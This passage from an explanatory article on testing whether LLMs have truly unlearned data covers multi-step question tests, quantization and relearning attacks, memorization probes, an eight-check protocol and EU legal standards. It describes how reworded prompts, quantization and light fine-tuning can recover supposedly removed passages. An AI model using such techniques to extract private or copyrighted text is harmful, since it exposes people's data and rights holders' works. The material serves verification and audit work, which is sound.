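The researchers start with the model before unlearning and ask it about a person, such as Stephen King. A language model turns the reply into simple statements, such as "Stephen King wrote The Shining". The program then asks about each new name in those statements and repeats the process, following fewer names at each step to keep the number manageable. For real people from the RWKU benchmark, this gave about 58 names and concepts per person after one step and 141 after three. Building one map of these names and concepts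 took between 228 and 1,942 calls to a model, but researchers can reuse it for every unlearning method.

Questions come from paths through the map. "Who wrote The Shining?" needs one step. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" needs two, because the model has to identify the book first. The test includes only questions the model could answer before unlearning.

The table shows the share of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 12 unlearning methods.

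| Steps in the question | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 33.9% |

The three-step questions were the hardest for the original model but recovered the most after unlearning, so the increase isn't due to easier questions. Replacing the names in two-step questions with aliases added another 2.4 points. The test has no control, since any general model will have been trained on text about Stephen King. Some answers may also be guesses based on the type of book described.

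Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disrupts the route a model uses to answer direct questions. Using a tool that translates internal states into words, they found that the model usually identifies the author in its middle layers when asked directly. In two-step questions, the model identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They didn't test whether moving the computation to other layers is why the model can recover the answer.

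The generated questions ranked the 12 methods in much the same order as RWKU's own tests, with a rank correlation of 0.87, so fixed questions may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though they underestimate how much each method leaves behind. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also combines multi-step questions with tests of whether forgotten material can return.

A recited passage has no chain of facts to follow, but the first stage of the method still applies. Before unlearning, a developer can record which parts of a text the model recites and which prompts produce them, as Cooper and colleagues did for whole books. The developer can then retest those parts after unlearning.

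### Tests inside the model

Prompts can only recover what the model can still write, but researchers with access to its parameters can look for information that no prompt has yet recovered.

The simplest way to check whether a passage remains in a model after unlearning is to quantize the model, because rounding its weights supplies no text. If the model outputs the passage after quantization but not before, unlearning had not removed it. Dorna and colleagues cite a case in which a model passed MUSE's privacy test for unlearning but no longer passed after quantization.

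Relearning is more powerful but harder to interpret. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models on small amounts of loosely related text. Training on general wiki information about the Harry Potter series was enough to make a model output memorized text from the books word for word. They conclude that current methods suppress outputs and don't reliably make the model forget.

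Earlier work mostly attributed this effect to the shared topic. Yoon and colleagues found that topic plays a limited role and similar sentence structure matters more, which fits their finding that unlearning weakens stock phrases before it weakens names. If they are right, a test that trains the model on text about the right subject but with the wrong sentence patterns could miss information that other training would bring back.

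The extra training in a relearning test may also teach the model something new, as Feng and colleagues found with TOFU questions. The test therefore needs a control that receives the same extra training, as in Dorna and colleagues' formula. If the unlearned model reproduces a chapter and the control does not, the words can't have come from the related text.

The least direct of these tests uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal states as input. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish texts a model had memorized, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from paraphrases it had not memorized. They then tested each probe on a memorized text left out of its training, so the probe could succeed only by detecting something that memorized texts have in common.

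Even two unmemorized paraphrases differ in style, and a probe could tell such pairs apart with about 80% accuracy in the middle layers of Mistral 7B. After Rupa and Andy subtracted this baseline, the remaining advantage for memorized text, averaged over layers, was 35 percentage points in Pythia 70M, 19 in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral 7B. Some of this advantage does not come from memorization, because an untrained Pythia 70M with random parameters still showed an advantage of 19 points. The untrained model's advantage was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last, while the trained model's peaked at 64 points in layer 4, so the middle layers provide better evidence of memorization.

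Rupa and Andy then made a small transformer unlearn the one sentence it had memorized. Five unlearning methods and a direct edit of the weights all left the probe's accuracy at 100%. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they note, a probe trained on a single memorized text can reach 100% just by recognizing its words. Four of the methods gave the same pattern on Pythia 70M, but for that model Rupa and Andy report the best accuracy over five layers, which reached 93% in one of 20 trials even with randomly shuffled labels.

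A probe also provides much less than a recovered passage, since it indicates that the model treats a text as familiar but doesn't produce the text. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction their probe relied on from the model's internal states, the probe's advantage in that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model still recited almost as well as before. A positive probe result may matter to someone who wants to hide that their records were in the training data, but it is weak evidence that anyone could extract a novel.

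| Test | Access needed | What a result above the control's shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted or reworded prompts | Ability to send prompts | Users can get the text from the model as it is |
| Probability of the continuation | Token probabilities | Repeated sampling would produce the text |
| Quantization | Parameters | The text survived, and routine compression can expose it |
| Relearning | Ability to train the model | The text survived, or the model relearns it unusually fast |
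| Probe | Internal states | The model still processes the text as familiar |

These tests can give different results without any of them being wrong. A model may not reveal the text in response to a thousand prompts but reveal it after a little training, in which case the text is safe from ordinary users but exposed to anyone who downloads the model. Results from inside the model can also conflict. Dorna and colleagues tried to read TOFU answers out of intermediate layers and got low scores with no clear pattern, whereas Rupa and Andy's probes found a signal in every model they tried. Reading out a whole answer is much harder than sorting texts into two groups, as the probes do, so it can fail even when a probe succeeds.

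### A protocol for memorized passages

The following checks combine the strengths of these tests for a developer who wants to show that a model has unlearned a text.

1. Set aside some prefixes before unlearning and keep them out of the training. Record what the original model recites from them. If the developer tests only the prefixes used for unlearning, success supports only the claim that those prompts no longer work. Success on the held-out prefixes supports the broader claim that the suppression carries over to other openings.

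2. Slide a window over the whole passage, moving both its start and its end, and count only the tokens that the model writes. One long match disproves the claim that the passage is gone. If there are none, the developer can say that no stretch of the tested length comes out when the prompt is the text just before it.

3. Change one word of the prefix at a time, using similar words in one set of prompts and random words in another. Run both sets on the model before and after unlearning. A recovery from either set shows that the suppression depends on exact wording. The comparison between them shows whether meaning matters, and so whether adding paraphrases to the unlearning data is likely to help.

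4. Give every method and model the same number of tries, and report the share of prompts that succeed as well as the best match. The share supports claims about ordinary users, and the best match supports claims about a determined attacker.

5. Run all the prompts on a control model that never saw the passage. If the unlearned model recovers no more than the control does, the developer can claim that the model behaves like one trained without the passage on these prompts, which is as close to a claim of removal as prompts can get.

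6. Compute the probability of the whole continuation for each prompt, or sample many outputs. This supports a claim about risk, such as "fewer than one output in 100,000 would contain the passage".

7. Test text that the model should keep, including text close to the forget set, such as other works by the same author. Shah and colleagues found that models kept 62% of facts one step away from the forgotten person and 68% of those two steps away, compared with about 98% before unlearning. Without this check, a developer can claim suppression but can't claim that it was selective.

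8. Test general ability with open-ended tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. JensUn, the method introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, reduced the worst-case score on TOFU by 98% in Yüce and colleagues' tests. The model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, fell only from 66.6% to 65.3%. But when a judge compared its answers to ordinary requests with the original model's, it won just 11% of the time, counting ties as half. A claim that unlearning did no harm needs both kinds of test.

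The number of passages tested limits how strong any of these claims can be. If a developer tests 100 randomly chosen passages and recovers none, up to 3% of all the passages could still be recoverable with the same prompts, at the 95% confidence level. The test requires a moderate amount of computation. Running 500 prompts for each of 100 passages on the original, unlearned and control models takes 150,000 probability calculations. Cooper and colleagues' method would need about as many to map five or six books the length of *The Great Gatsby* in one model.

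A developer who plans to release the parameters should add tests of quantization and relearning, because anyone who downloads the model can do both. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other places where a system can keep text, including search indexes, caches and the stored memory of AI agents. A company that runs a chatbot could therefore use a pass on all eight checks to justify a claim about the model, but not about the whole chatbot.

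### What a legal standard might require

European data protection law already has a standard that resembles this kind of testing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set it out in Opinion 28/2024. An AI model counts as anonymous, and therefore falls outside the law, only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

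The opinion doesn't prescribe a test for unlearning, but a check with only the original prompt would be hard to defend under this standard. Changing a word in the prompt or starting from the next line takes no skill, so people are surely "reasonably likely" to do it. Relearning would probably count too for a model that anyone can download, but much less so for one that users can reach only through a chat window. "Insignificant" also implies a probability, which greedy decoding can't provide. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that people who ask for removal care whether the content is inaccessible, however the prompt is phrased.

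A developer may also have to unlearn different people's data from the same model at different times, because Lee and colleagues read the General Data Protection Regulation as giving companies 30 days to act on each erasure request. When Lee and colleagues applied four unlearning requests in a row, performance on retained text tended to fall with each one. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests after every request, including tests of passages unlearned earlier.

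Copyright liability may instead depend on whether the model itself contains a copy. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. The court held that lyrics memorized in a model's parameters were reproductions under copyright law, relying on the fact that simple prompts could produce them. On that reasoning, blocking one prompt would not help a developer if another simple prompt still produced the lyrics.
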